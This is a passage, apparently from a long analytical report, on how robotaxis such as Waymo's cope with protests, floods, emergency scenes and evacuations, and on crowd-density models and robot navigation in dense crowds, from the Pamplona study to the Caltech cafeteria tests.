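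Withdrawing cars during a march is reasonable, since they might block the route or get trapped, but a four-day closure is much harder to defend. Uber and Lyft were still offering rides to the Mission, though their human drivers may have been better able to avoid trouble. Buses are a stronger comparison, because the city rerouted some at the height of the protests and then returned them to their normal routes. If a bus could get through on Thursday morning, a Waymo probably could too.

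People who take a robotaxi to a march may not be able to take one home. This matters most to those who cannot walk far and to those who choose robotaxis because they feel unsafe alone with a driver. If companies published the boundary of the area where service is suspended and the time the suspension ends, these passengers could plan another way back. Companies can do this for marches with an announced route, but they have less notice of spontaneous protests.

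The rule for closing an area should also ignore why a crowd has gathered. A company could base the rule on the expected number of people and the planned street closures, which would treat a march and a parade alike. A festive crowd destroyed the car in the Chinatown fire, so avoiding only protests would penalise lawful marchers without protecting cars from other crowds.

### Video of the people outside

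Each Waymo car has 29 cameras, according to the company, so a car that passes a march records the people in it. In April 2025, 404 Media reported that Los Angeles police had obtained video from a Waymo while investigating a hit-and-run by another driver. Waymo said at the time that it gives police information only in response to a valid legal request, usually a warrant, subpoena or court order. It also said it narrows requests that are too broad and sometimes objects to producing any information.

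Gioino reports that some activists claimed the cars' video went to the Los Angeles police. According to Michigan Public (2026), anger over this possibility apparently motivated the vandalism at the 2025 protests, but there is no evidence that police used Waymo video in this way. The fear was still reasonable, since police had already obtained Waymo video in the hit-and-run case.

Attacks on the cars also give police a strong reason to request video. Five days after the Los Angeles fires, the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives took the lead in investigating them. Video that showed the arsonists could also show people nearby who had done nothing illegal. A request for ten minutes from one car exposes far fewer of them than a request for a whole evening from every car in the district, so Waymo's promise to narrow requests is useful. But marchers cannot check how Waymo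 applies it, and the company's statement gives no limit on how long it keeps the video.

Keeping robotaxis away from a march also keeps their cameras away, so some marchers may welcome a closure that leaves others without a ride home.

Passengers may find it harder than the police to get the video. Watson asked Waymo for the recording of the attack on his car, and Barmann reports that the company refused because he had no proper legal justification. San Francisco police classed the attack as "malicious mischief" and could not seek a warrant for the video unless Waymo, as the owner of the damaged car, wanted to press charges.

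## Floods, fires, evacuations and emergency scenes

A company can keep its robotaxis away from a march if it knows the route, but house fires and shootings happen without warning, so the cars have to recognise those scenes when they arrive. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars failing to do this. Some had driven into active emergency scenes, some had blocked ambulances and fire crews, and some had not responded to flares, smoke or cones.

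Jonathan Morrison, the agency's administrator, called this a "functional insufficiency". The term comes from the international standard ISO 21448 and describes a system that is dangerous even though nothing in it has broken. Either its designers specified the wrong behaviour, or its sensors and software are not good enough to produce the right behaviour. A company therefore can't refute this description by showing that every part was working.

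Morrison also denied that emergency scenes are "edge cases", which a developer could more easily defend leaving to remote agents. Waymo was providing more than 500,000 paid trips a week by May, according to TNW's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods*. Even if only one trip in 10,000 came upon an active emergency, the fleet would encounter 50 a week.

The letter names no company and lists no incidents. TNW's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* connects it to Waymo, citing a TechCrunch investigation that found at least six incidents up to March in which first responders had to take control of a Waymo. In one, the officer was responding to a mass shooting. In June, another officer moved a Waymo that was blocking crews on their way to a gas explosion at an apartment building. TechCrunch's count probably understates the interference because it leaves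 out cars that crews drove around or waited behind.

NHTSA asked companies only for meetings to hear their solutions, although TNW's headline says they had to fix the problem by the end of July. Neither NHTSA nor the companies seem to have published the proposals. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) points out that the letter is not a binding rule and sets no performance standard. On 30 July, NHTSA opened a public docket for new guidance on emergency responders and remote assistance, among other subjects. Representative Kevin Mullin of California has introduced a bill that would require minimum performance standards within two years, with civil penalties for companies that do not comply.

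California's motor-vehicle department acted sooner, barring Waymo from the state's freeways on 17 November. Three of the company's cars had entered an active construction zone, and another had tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were forming a blockade, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Waymo said none of the incidents caused a collision or an injury.

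In San Francisco and Phoenix, 911 dispatchers email robotaxi companies during emergencies so that their cars can avoid the area, Marketplace (2025) reports. This helps with a fire that burns for hours, but it does little in the first few minutes, when dispatchers have more urgent work and the nearest robotaxi may already be on the street.

### The San Antonio flood and the recall

On 20 April 2026, floodwater swept an empty Waymo into Salado Creek in San Antonio, Texas (Navarro and Clayton, 2026, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*). Crews recovered it four days later, WDBO reports. Waymo had launched its service in the city only in late February.

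Waymo's account is in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The car was on a road with a 40 mph limit when it detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and continued at a lower speed. The defect Waymo reported is that, on faster roads, its cars may slow but not stop when they detect a flooded lane they may be unable to cross. TNW's explanation, that the software had no rule for a hard stop at water, is a reasonable guess, but Waymo left the space for the cause blank in the filing.

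On 24 April, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 driving systems, all those the company had in vehicles capable of driverless operation. In a recall under American law, a company formally admits a defect and must remedy it, but the cars need not leave the road. Waymo owned all the cars, so it had no customers to notify.

Waymo's interim remedy narrowed the conditions in which its cars could operate, using weather controls and map changes to make them less likely to encounter a flooded fast road. It did not change how a car responds to water. Waymo applied these limits to the whole fleet on the day of the flood. NHTSA replied in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that Waymo had not yet supplied a remedy and would have to file an amended report.

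### Atlanta, one month later

The limits did not keep an empty Waymo out of floodwater in Atlanta on 20 May. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, the car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any alert and before any of the company's internal triggers took effect. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that one car needed recovery and that the storm had "temporarily waylaid" a handful of others.

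One of the others was carrying Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, whose 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. Her car first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church car park. About 15 minutes later it entered a flooded road at normal speed, stopped for five to ten minutes and got out by itself. Finally it got stuck under a bridge, where it had taken the right-hand lane although the water was shallower on the left and other cars were getting through. Knudsen said an agent had to reverse the car out twice. Waymo says its agents never drive remotely, so the agent may have suggested a path for the car to reverse along.

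In San Antonio, the software detected the water and chose the wrong response. If Knudsen is right that her car entered the flooded road at normal speed, it probably did not detect the water or took it for a puddle. A rule that made cars stop at deep water would have fixed the San Antonio mistake, but it would not have helped a car that failed to recognize deep water. The car park was a different problem, because the car was trying to reach a minimal risk condition and the place it chose to stop was under water.

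The newspaper also asked Waymo how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main. Waymo did not answer. Its interim remedy would have done little in such a flood because it relied on weather controls.

### Why water is hard to judge

CleanTechnica's *Waymo Robotaxis Have To Take A Break In Atlanta* (2026) asks how a robotaxi can determine how flooded a road is. A robotaxi's sensors can often detect water, but none reliably measures its depth.

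A camera mostly records light reflected from the water's surface, so five centimetres of muddy water can look the same as fifty, especially at night. Lidar needs some of its laser light to return to the sensor. From a sensor two metres above the ground, a beam meets the road 30 metres ahead at less than four degrees, and at that angle smooth water reflects about two thirds of the light away from the car. Most of the rest enters the water, where mud scatters or absorbs it. This often leaves a gap in the 3D picture, but a shallow puddle can leave one too. Automotive radar penetrates water by a millimetre at most, so it cannot reach the road underneath.

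Small differences in depth matter a great deal. If a car has mass *m*, an underside of area *A* and ground clearance *c*, and water has density ρ, the car starts to float at a depth of roughly

$$d = c + \frac{m}{\rho A}.$$

A two-tonne car with an underside of eight square metres and 17 centimetres of clearance starts to float in 42 centimetres of water, which is about knee-deep. A current can push it sideways in shallower water. But a car that stopped for any water on the road would be useless in the rain, and on a 40 mph road the driver behind might hit it. This may be why Waymo's software slowed the car but did not stop it, although the company has not said so.

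Software can estimate depth indirectly from a stored map. Still water is level, so if the software can find where the water's edge crosses the road, it can subtract the mapped height of the road further on from the height at that edge. Where an underpass dips 60 centimetres below the water's edge, the water at the bottom is 60 centimetres deep. The method assumes that the road is still intact. UPI (2026) notes that shallow-looking water can hide washed-out pavement, stalled vehicles and fast currents from both people and automated systems. Other traffic is also a useful clue, and under the bridge in Atlanta it pointed to the left-hand lane.

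Human drivers misjudge water as well. The Atlanta storm submerged several ordinary vehicles and closed all the northbound lanes of the Downtown Connector, one of the city's main motorways. But far more ordinary cars than Waymos were on the road, so a fair comparison would need the number stuck per mile driven in the rain, which nobody has published. A fleet does have the clear advantage that its operator can restrict every car at once. Waymo restricted all 3,791 of its cars on the day of the San Antonio flood, and no road agency could change the habits of that many human drivers so quickly.

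### When to suspend service

After the flooding in Atlanta, Waymo paused service there and in Austin, Dallas and Houston. Service in San Antonio had been paused since April. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) counts one more city than TNW. The San Antonio pause lasted five months. Atlanta's lasted about a week, according to Witherite Law Group, a law firm that cites the Journal-Constitution.

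The National Weather Service issues a flash flood watch when conditions favour flooding and a warning when flooding has begun or is about to. Waymo has suspended service because of a warning at least once. On Christmas Day 2025, it told San Francisco customers through its app that it had paused service because of a flash flood warning, according to *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas* (Small, 2025).

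FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that San Antonio had two such warnings on 20 April, both tagged as a "considerable" threat. If either was in effect for the road when the car reached the water, Waymo applied a looser rule in Texas than it had in California four months earlier. The Christmas pause came five days after the San Francisco blackout, which may have made the company more cautious there.

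Waymo made the decision in each of these cases, not the Weather Service or the city. It told the Journal-Constitution that official alerts are "just one of the inputs" it monitors. It has not published the threshold at which it stops service, so outsiders cannot tell in advance whether it will do so for a given forecast.

Forecasters have a simple rule for decisions of this kind. If a pause costs *C*, and running through a flood costs *L*, the operator should pause when the chance of a flood, *p*, satisfies

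$$p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

Suppose that pausing service for an afternoon cancels 4,000 rides, and that a flood with the fleet on the road does as much harm as cancelling 40,000. The operator should then pause whenever the chance of a flood is above 10%. Nine in ten pauses close to that threshold will prove unnecessary, so a run of false alarms doesn't prove that the rule is too strict. The operator loses the fares when it pauses, but much of the harm from a flooded fleet falls on other people, including anyone waiting for an ambulance stuck behind a stalled car. If the operator counted only a quarter of that fleet's total harm, it would wait until the chance of a flood reached 40%.

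A correct decision to take cars off the road can still come too late, because clearing the streets takes time. If it takes 45 minutes and the warning comes 30 minutes before the water, some cars will still be driving back when the flood arrives. In Atlanta, even an instant response to the official alert would have been too late for the first car. Rain gauges and weather radar could give an earlier signal. The fleet could also provide one if the first car to find water marked that road as closed for the others.

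When service returned to San Antonio in September, Waymo said it had adjusted its alerts to react quickly to heavy rain and had improved its software's detection of floodwater, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). It is unclear whether these changes were the final remedy the recall required.

Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026) reports that Waymo had tracked the 18 November storm in San Francisco for hours and reduced its fleet before it stopped service at about 11 am. At least two cars still got stuck. One blocked the flooded junction of Oak and Cole streets, and the other was disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026). Far fewer cars got stuck than in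 the December blackout, probably in part because the fleet was smaller. But the storm was forecast, so Waymo could have stopped service earlier, unlike in Atlanta.

Five days later, Waymo closed its whole Bay Area service before the next storms, at 4 am on the Monday of Thanksgiving week, citing forecasts, exceptionally high tides and public safety advice. It had announced the pause on Sunday, and the city was already asking people to avoid nonessential travel. Passengers had time to make other plans, which makes an early pause much less disruptive than a sudden one.

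### Could robotaxis evacuate people?

No city appears to have used a robotaxi fleet to evacuate a district, so the case for doing so rests on evacuations that went badly without one. In *Could Autonomous Vehicles Save Lives in Disasters?*, Boswell cites New Orleans, where more than 1,400 people died in Hurricane Katrina in 2005, many because they had no transport. Boswell argues that a dispatch system could have sent automated cars across the region and timed departures according to risk and road capacity. Boswell accepts that relying on such a system could make a disaster worse if it failed, but thinks it would still be better than leaving behind people who have no car.

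Driverless cars have a real attraction here, because nobody has to persuade a driver to go back towards a fire or a flood. Their weakness is capacity. If *N* vehicles each carry *k* people and a round trip takes *T* hours, the number of people they move per hour is

$$\frac{Nk}{T}.$$

A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each carrying three people to a shelter 30 miles away, would move 1,000 people an hour if the drive out took two hours in traffic and returning empty and reloading took another hour. At that rate, evacuating 20,000 people without cars would take 20 hours. Sixty 50-seat buses on the same timetable would move as many people and take up far less of the road. The robotaxis would also have to recharge after two or three round trips, which may be impossible in a power cut. They would be more useful for collecting people who cannot walk to a bus stop.

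Evacuation conditions also depend on the hazard. People usually have a day or more to leave before a hurricane, while the roads are still dry and the mobile network works. In a wildfire they may have an hour, with smoke on the road and many people phoning at once. In California, Waymo's cars are also now legally barred from the freeways that an evacuation would probably depend on.

*Leveraging Robotaxis to Support Transit Riders in Emergencies* (Ghaffar, Yu and Hyland, 2025) considers the more modest job of backing up a disrupted railway. Cars can pass one another and drive around a broken section of track, which trains cannot easily do. Using robotaxis this way should work well after a derailment or a signal fault, but it would have worked badly in the San Francisco blackout, which closed a train station and stalled the robotaxis on the same evening.

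### Households that depend on robotaxis

In *Regulating Robotaxis*, Smith and Wansley (2026) consider a future in which robotaxis may have put other kinds of transport out of business. Today 92% of American households have a motor vehicle, and most can evacuate in it. If many households gave up their cars, they would depend on a few companies to evacuate them. Smith and Wansley therefore want regulators to require, "at some point", that robotaxi companies be able to meet the demand for transport in an emergency, either individually or together.

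A shared fleet saves money because one robotaxi can replace several private cars when people travel at different times. In an evacuation, they all want to travel at once. If 100,000 households have given up their cars and share 10,000 robotaxis, each carrying one household at a time on a three-hour round trip, the last households leave 27 hours after the first. With private cars, the traffic would be terrible, but no household would have to wait for a car to come back.

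Smith, summarising the plans that the two authors want, recognises that a big enough fleet would not be sufficient. Companies and regulators should also prepare for lost communications, for more requests than remote agents and retrieval crews can handle, and for streets that the vehicles have blocked. Smith wants local officials involved because they often know the most about these problems but have the least power over them.

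Keeping spare cars idle until a disaster is also expensive. Companies could reduce the cost by meeting the duty together, or by borrowing cars from another city if the same storm isn't heading there. The cars would still have to be running when people needed them. Waymo's pause before the Thanksgiving storms was sensible while most residents had another way to travel, but a household without one would have had to leave by Sunday night.

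## How dense crowds move, and why robots stop in them

A robotaxi may fail to find a way through a crowd even when the people are friendly, the evening is clear and the mobile signal is good. Its planner relies on forecasts of where people will walk, which work while people have room to choose their path. As the crowd thickens, people lose that choice, and the forecasts leave the car less and less space.

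### From walking to shuffling

Crowd density is the number of people per square metre. At 0.5, people walk almost as fast as they would alone. At 2, they walk at less than half that speed. At 4, each person has a square 50 centimetres wide, about the width of an adult's shoulders, so people can hardly avoid touching. Beyond that, the crowd can begin to move as a mass, carrying people along whether or not they want to move.

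Researchers have measured this slowing since 1937, according to *The Fundamental Diagram of Pedestrian Movement Revisited*, and they often cite a curve by Weidmann, a transport engineer in Zurich. Kretz, Lohmiller and Schlaich (2015), in *The Social Force Model and its Relation to the Kladek Formula*, give it as

$$v = 1.34\left(1-e^{-1.913\left(\frac{1}{\rho}-\frac{1}{5.4}\right)}\right),$$

where *v* is the walking speed in metres per second and ρ is the density. People walk at 1.34 metres a second when they have the street to themselves and stop altogether at 5.4 people per square metre. The constant 1.913 sets how early the slowing begins. Multiplying speed by density gives the flow, the number of people who pass each second through every metre of the street's width.

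| People per square metre | Speed (metres per second) | Flow (people per second per metre of width) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

On this curve, the flow of people along a street peaks at about 1.75 people per square metre. Above that density, flow falls as the crowd gets denser, so if people keep arriving at the same rate, the density rises further.

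The bottom rows of the table are the least reliable. Kladek devised the formula in 1966 for cars in cities, and Weidmann later fitted it to 25 sets of pedestrian data. Most of the measurements above 1.8 people per square metre came from pedestrians walking in several directions, according to *Enhanced empirical data for the fundamental diagram and the flow through bottlenecks* (2008). *How many people can simultaneously move through a pedestrian space?* (2019) adds that no laboratory experiment had measured a crowd as it slowed to a standstill, because doing so would endanger the participants.

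### People as separate walkers

The formula describes an average. To simulate individuals, many researchers start from a model that Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, published in 1995. It treats a pedestrian's motives as if they were forces and adds them up:

$$\frac{d\vec w}{dt}=\frac{v^0\vec e-\vec v}{\tau}+\sum_{\beta}\vec F_{\beta}+\sum_{B}\vec F_{B}+\sum_{i}\vec F_{i}+\text{fluctuations}.$$

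The left side is the change in *w*, the velocity the pedestrian wants. The actual velocity *v* equals *w*, except that the model caps the speed at 1.3 times the person's normal walking speed.

The first term on the right accelerates the pedestrian towards the desired speed *v*⁰ in the direction *e* of the destination. Helbing and Molnár used an average desired speed of 1.34 metres a second and a relaxation time τ of half a second, so someone standing still with nothing in the way starts accelerating at about 2.7 metres per second squared.

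The second term adds a repulsion from every other pedestrian β. It falls off exponentially with distance, and it extends further ahead of a walking person than to the side, because others leave room for that person's next step. For someone standing still at a distance of *d* metres, it comes to

$$7e^{-d/0.3}$$

metres per second squared. That is 0.25 at one metre, which hardly affects a walker, and 1.3 at half a metre, which is about half the strength of the urge to move forward.

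The third term is a similar repulsion from walls and kerbs (*B*). The fourth is an attraction to things such as friends or street performers (*i*), which fades as the pedestrian loses interest. People and objects outside a 200-degree field of view count half as much as those inside it. The random fluctuations cover cases such as two people who could equally well pass on the left or the right.

With only some of these terms included, the simulated pedestrians formed lanes on a busy walkway and took turns going through a narrow door in bursts, as real pedestrians do. Helbing and Molnár did not give the simulated pedestrians solid bodies. They wrote that doing so would be more realistic but would change nothing, because the simulated pedestrians always kept enough distance from each other. People in a packed crowd cannot keep that distance.

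### The square in Pamplona

Every 6 July, more than 5,000 people crowd into the Plaza Consistorial in Pamplona, Spain, to wait for the San Fermín festival to open at noon. The square measures about 50 metres by 20. A team led by the physicist Denis Bartolo filmed the crowd from surrounding balconies in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2024 (Gu, Guiselin and colleagues, *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds*, 2025). Their software detected people's heads to measure the crowd's density, and tracked small patches of the image from frame to frame to measure the speed and direction of each part of the crowd.

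The crowd's density rose steadily all morning to an average of nearly six people per square metre, with up to nine in places. The crowd stayed fairly calm until about half an hour before the opening, when the average reached 4.0 ± 0.5 people per square metre. Groups of hundreds then began to move together in circles rather than back and forth, with no music or signal to set the rhythm. Each turn took about 18 seconds, and clockwise and anticlockwise turns were equally common.

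The distance between the walls affected how fast the crowd circled. After the opening, a security team divided the crowd in two, and each half circled faster than the whole crowd had. Gu and colleagues found that the time per turn is proportional to the width of the space, so if a turn takes 18 seconds in a space 23 metres wide, it would take about eight seconds in one ten metres wide.

They then ran the same analysis on public video of the 2010 Love Parade, a music festival in Duisburg, Germany, where 21 people died and hundreds were injured when the crowd got out of control, according to Physics Today's *Dense crowds follow their own rules*. As the disaster began, the density was about eight people per square metre and the crowd was moving in the same kind of circles. Earlier researchers had called this motion turbulent, which would make it close to unpredictable. Gu and colleagues propose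 using the circling as an alarm, because it is visible on video while people are still moving by less than a body's width.

The alarm would show that people have lost control of where they go, but not that anyone is about to die, since the Pamplona crowd circled in all four years without a disaster. Both crowds were also confined, and a crowd that can spill into side streets may behave differently at the same density.

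### What the square implies for models

Weidmann's curve of walking speed against crowd density falls to zero at 5.4 people per square metre, but the Pamplona crowd was moving vigorously at nearly six. Gu and colleagues also found no correlation between local density and local speed, so no curve relating the two would fit.

Chatagnon, Tordeux and Chraibi (2025), in *Exploring Dense Crowd Dynamics*, review three decades of pedestrian models and conclude that the models work reasonably well while people are avoiding one another. Once bodies touch, people are mainly trying to stay upright, and a push can travel through many of them. In the worst case their bodies lock together, which the review calls wedging. *Learning Extremely High Density Crowds as Active Matters* (2025), which forecasts crowds of six to eight people per square metre from video, excluded simulated data because existing simulators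 do not produce realistic motion at such densities. Testing a car in a simulated crowd that dense would have the same problem.

A model of a dense crowd can still simulate individuals, but it cannot assume that their own intentions determine where they go. Gu and colleagues treat the crowd as a single body, with walls that push it back like a spring and feet that push against the ground. *When legs and bodies synchronize* (2026) obtains similar circular motion, at about 12 seconds a turn, from simulated individuals whose legs and upper bodies go in and out of balance.

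A robotaxi's software makes this assumption if it forecasts each person's path from that person's speed and apparent destination. In a crowd like Pamplona's, a push that began ten metres away may be about to move the person beside the bumper a metre sideways, and observing that person more closely would not reveal the push. Gu and colleagues estimate that the groups that move together can weigh more than ten tonnes, about five times as much as the car.

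### Why a robot stops when there is room

Robots get stuck in crowds far thinner than this. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot" problem. Once a robot's surroundings are complex enough, its planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops even though it could have got through.

Suppose two people stand four metres apart, measured from centre to centre, and a robot 0.7 metres wide wants to pass between them. Each has a radius of 0.3 metres. The robot does not know where they will go next, so for every second it looks ahead it adds another 0.5 metres to the margin around each of them. After *t* seconds, the gap in its forecast is

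$$4-2(0.3+0.5t)=3.4-t$$

metres wide. Beyond 2.7 seconds it is narrower than the robot. If the robot is four metres away and moves at one metre a second, it will arrive in four seconds, by which time the forecast gap has vanished. It therefore stops, although the real gap is nearly five times its own width.

The robot could move closer and look again. From two metres away, it would reach the pair after two seconds, when the forecast still leaves a gap of 1.4 metres. But if a second pair stands two metres behind the first, the robot would reach them after four seconds, and the forecast again leaves no way through. The problem repeats as the robot advances, because in a crowd there are always more people behind each pair.

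If better forecasts slowed the margin's growth to 0.2 metres a second, the gap would stay open for almost seven seconds. But Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that even perfect forecasts of each person would not be enough. Two people walking towards the robot side by side, 0.9 metres apart, leave only 0.3 metres between their bodies. If the robot expects them to keep to their paths whatever it does, it has to go round them both. In one cafeteria run, a robot planning this way hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

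### Forecasting people and robot together

People pass through such narrow gaps all the time because the others make room. If the two walkers each step 0.25 metres aside, the gap widens from 0.3 to 0.8 metres and the robot fits. Trautman and Krause proposed forecasting everyone's paths jointly, treating the robot as one more member of the crowd.

The version in Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, gives every combination of paths a probability proportional to

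$$\psi \times p(f_R)\,p(f_1)\cdots p(f_n).$$

Here *p*(*f*₁) is the probability of person 1's path if nobody else were there, and *p*(*f*_R) is the same for the robot. The factor ψ penalises combinations in which any two of them come too close. For each pair at each moment, it contributes

$$1-\alpha e^{-d/2h^2},$$

where *d* is the distance between them, *h* sets the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strict it is. The robot finds the most probable combination, takes the first step of its own path in it, and then measures and calculates again.

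Suppose, as a simplified example, that each of two walkers, considered alone, has a 40% chance of moving far enough aside, and that the robot's model assigns a 90% probability to going straight and 10% to a detour. Going straight while both walkers make room scores 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If either stays on course, going straight scores zero because it ends in a collision. The best-scoring detour, with both walkers staying on course, scores 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036, so the robot goes straight.

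A planner that assumed the walkers would ignore the robot would calculate an 84% chance that at least one of them stays in the way. The joint forecast predicts a gap only because it assumes people will help make one. If they do respond to the robot, the 84% figure is far too high. If they don't, it is correct, and the joint forecast has sent the robot towards a collision that it must brake to avoid.

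Trautman and Patel, in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, reject a cruder method in which the robot picks its path and assumes that everyone will give way. They call such a robot "overaggressive and potentially dangerous" because it behaves as if it controlled the crowd. The joint method is better because the robot also gives way, but it still fails if the people do not adjust as predicted.

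### Lunchtime at Caltech

Trautman and colleagues tested the idea in a student cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology, where a wheeled robot had to cross six metres of floor among people fetching lunch. They completed 488 runs over about three months. An operator stayed within a few metres to stop the robot in an emergency.

The planner that ignored cooperation was unsafe in 80 of 126 runs, according to Trautman and Patel's slides. The best joint planner, which also guessed which food counter each person was heading for, was unsafe in 21 of 108. Without those guesses, it was unsafe in 25 of 89. A simple reactive planner failed at densities above 0.55 people per square metre.

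The advantage disappeared at the highest densities, where the joint planner was unsafe in all five runs and the other planner in 15 of 16. Trautman and colleagues nevertheless describe their best planner as comparable to human remote operators at close to one person per square metre. Five runs are too few to establish that. According to the slides, the humans did better at every density, although even they found it extremely hard to steer through the densest crowds.

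The density figures also need some care, because the researchers scaled them so that the busiest crowd counted as 1. They describe that crowd as standing shoulder to shoulder, which would normally mean several people per square metre. But the cafeteria usually held up to 30 people at lunch and the test area measured 20 square metres, so the true peak could have been about 1.5 people per square metre if everyone was in the test area.

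People also had to notice the robot before they could cooperate with it. The first version, a low platform with a laptop on top, was nearly invisible to diners at densities above 0.3. The team gave it a torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

### When simulated people stop cooperating

In *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) sent a robot through 20 simulated pedestrians to measure how much robots depend on pedestrians making way for them. They varied the average chance that a pedestrian who could see the robot would take it into account, and ran each planner 500 times at each setting. H2INT, their own planner, learned by trial and error among pedestrians who became less and less responsive. ORCA, an older rule, picks the nearest collision-free velocity and relies on others to do half the avoiding. AIG-GST is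 another learned planner.

| Planner | 70% chance: success / collision | 50% chance: success / collision | 30% chance: success / collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| H2INT | 99% / 1% | 97% / 3% | 94% / 6% |
| ORCA | 97% / 3% | 91% / 9% | 78% / 22% |
| AIG-GST | 92% / 6% | 86% / 14% | 82% / 18% |
| Social force | 65% / 32% | 46% / 52% | 31% / 69% |

Every planner did worse as people responded less. ORCA lost 19 percentage points, probably in part because the simulated pedestrians also follow ORCA, so at the first setting most of them behaved much as the planner assumes. H2INT lost only five points, which suggests that a robot can learn to rely less on people's cooperation.

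The robots failed by hitting people and rarely by freezing. No planner ran out of time in more than 6% of runs. Designers can trade one kind of failure for the other by changing the penalty for a collision, and a robotaxi company must set that penalty very high. Even a 6% collision rate would be unacceptable for a car, so a car with H2INT's skill would have to stop in many situations where the simulated robot kept going.

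Researchers usually count a robot as frozen when its run exceeds a time limit. In *TASC* (2026), a study of service robots among five to ten pedestrians, the limit is 20 seconds. A robot that sensibly waits 30 seconds for a group to pass would fail the simulation. In California, a robotaxi would have to wait longer than that for the delay to count as a stoppage event.

*HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures freezing more directly, as the share of time in which the robot's speed falls to zero. Its robot avoids much of this freezing by following a group that is going its way, so that the people in front open the path. The method worked without retraining in a public museum and at Expo 2025 in Osaka. A robotaxi could use the same method to leave a fireworks show at walking pace behind the crowd, provided the crowd is going the same way.

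### How dense were the tests?

Researchers use the word "crowd" for a wide range of densities. In CrowdNav, one of the most widely used simulators, 20 people and a robot share an area 12 metres by 12, according to *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025). That is about 0.14 people per square metre.

*EvoPlan* (2026) varies what it calls crowd density in a simulated factory, from an empty floor to 50 pedestrians. The densest setting was 0.041 people per square metre, which gives each person as much room as a small studio flat. Collisions began at about 0.016 people per square metre and averaged 2.5 per run with 50 people. *EvoPlan* describes this as degrading gracefully because performance declined without a sudden collapse. The Pamplona crowd began to circle at about 100 times the density of the densest setting.

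| Setting | People per square metre |
|---|---|
| Simulated factory (*EvoPlan*) | 0 to 0.041 |
| CrowdNav simulator | 0.14 |
| Caltech cafeteria (Trautman and colleagues) | up to about 1, on a scaled measure |
| Pamplona, start of circling (Gu and colleagues) | 4 |
| Pamplona, just before noon (Gu and colleagues) | nearly 6 on average, 9 in places |
| Love Parade, onset of disaster (Gu and colleagues) | about 8 |

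Recorded data have a similar gap. The standard benchmark for software that predicts pedestrians' paths, ETH-UCY, consists of five sets of recordings of people walking in public places. Zhu and colleagues selected its busier stretches, with at least five people in view, and these still averaged 7.3 people per scene. If a scene covered 100 square metres, that would be 0.07 people per square metre. *ACME* (2026), a new dataset from several countries, adds busier places, including a museum in Japan.

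Festival data are beginning to fill the gap. In 2022, researchers filmed the Festival of Lights in Lyon, France, from above. *Social LSTM with Dynamic Occupancy Modeling for Realistic Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2025) uses 5,195 paths from it, at densities from 0.2 to 2.2 people per square metre. *VISTA* (2025) tests its predictor on more than 7,000 paths from the same festival, at densities up to four. These densities cover the range in which people slow down and start to touch, but end at the density where the Pamplona crowd began to move as a mass.

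The Lyon data show that festival crowds move more slowly than Weidmann's curve predicts. At their average density of 0.95 people per square metre, the curve gives a speed of about 1.1 metres a second, but the people in Lyon averaged 0.62. They had come to look at the lights, and some were walking against the flow. Software trained on commuters would predict that they'd clear a crossing almost twice as fast as they did.

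*VISTA* uses 3.2 seconds of each person's movement to predict the next 4.8 seconds, a common choice in this field. In Pamplona, 3.2 seconds is less than a fifth of one turn, so the input would show people drifting in one direction, with nothing to indicate that they were about to circle back.

Evaluations can also leave crowds out. *Narrate2Nav* (2025) tested a robot in the real world but omitted its "Navigation in Crowds" scenario, citing fairness, because every model, including its own, performed worse there. The remaining four scenarios alone would make such robots seem more ready for a festival than they are.

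Nobody seems to have measured the density of the crowd around the robotaxis that stalled at the Golden Gate fireworks, so we can't say which of these tests came closest to matching it. Published accounts give the size of the crowd but not the area it filled. Cameras that estimate density could measure it at future events.

### From a small robot to a two-tonne car

By the same arithmetic, the gap between the two people becomes too narrow for a car two metres wide after 1.4 seconds, compared with 2.7 for the robot. The car is also about five metres long, so at a brisk walking pace of 1.5 metres a second it needs more than three seconds to pass completely between them, even if its front bumper is already level with them. To get through within 1.4 seconds, it would have to travel at 13 kilometres an hour with a person less than a metre from each side.

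Length and width also determine how likely a car is to find an empty space at all. If people stood at random with density ρ, the chance of finding nobody in an area *A* would be

$$e^{-\rho A}.$$

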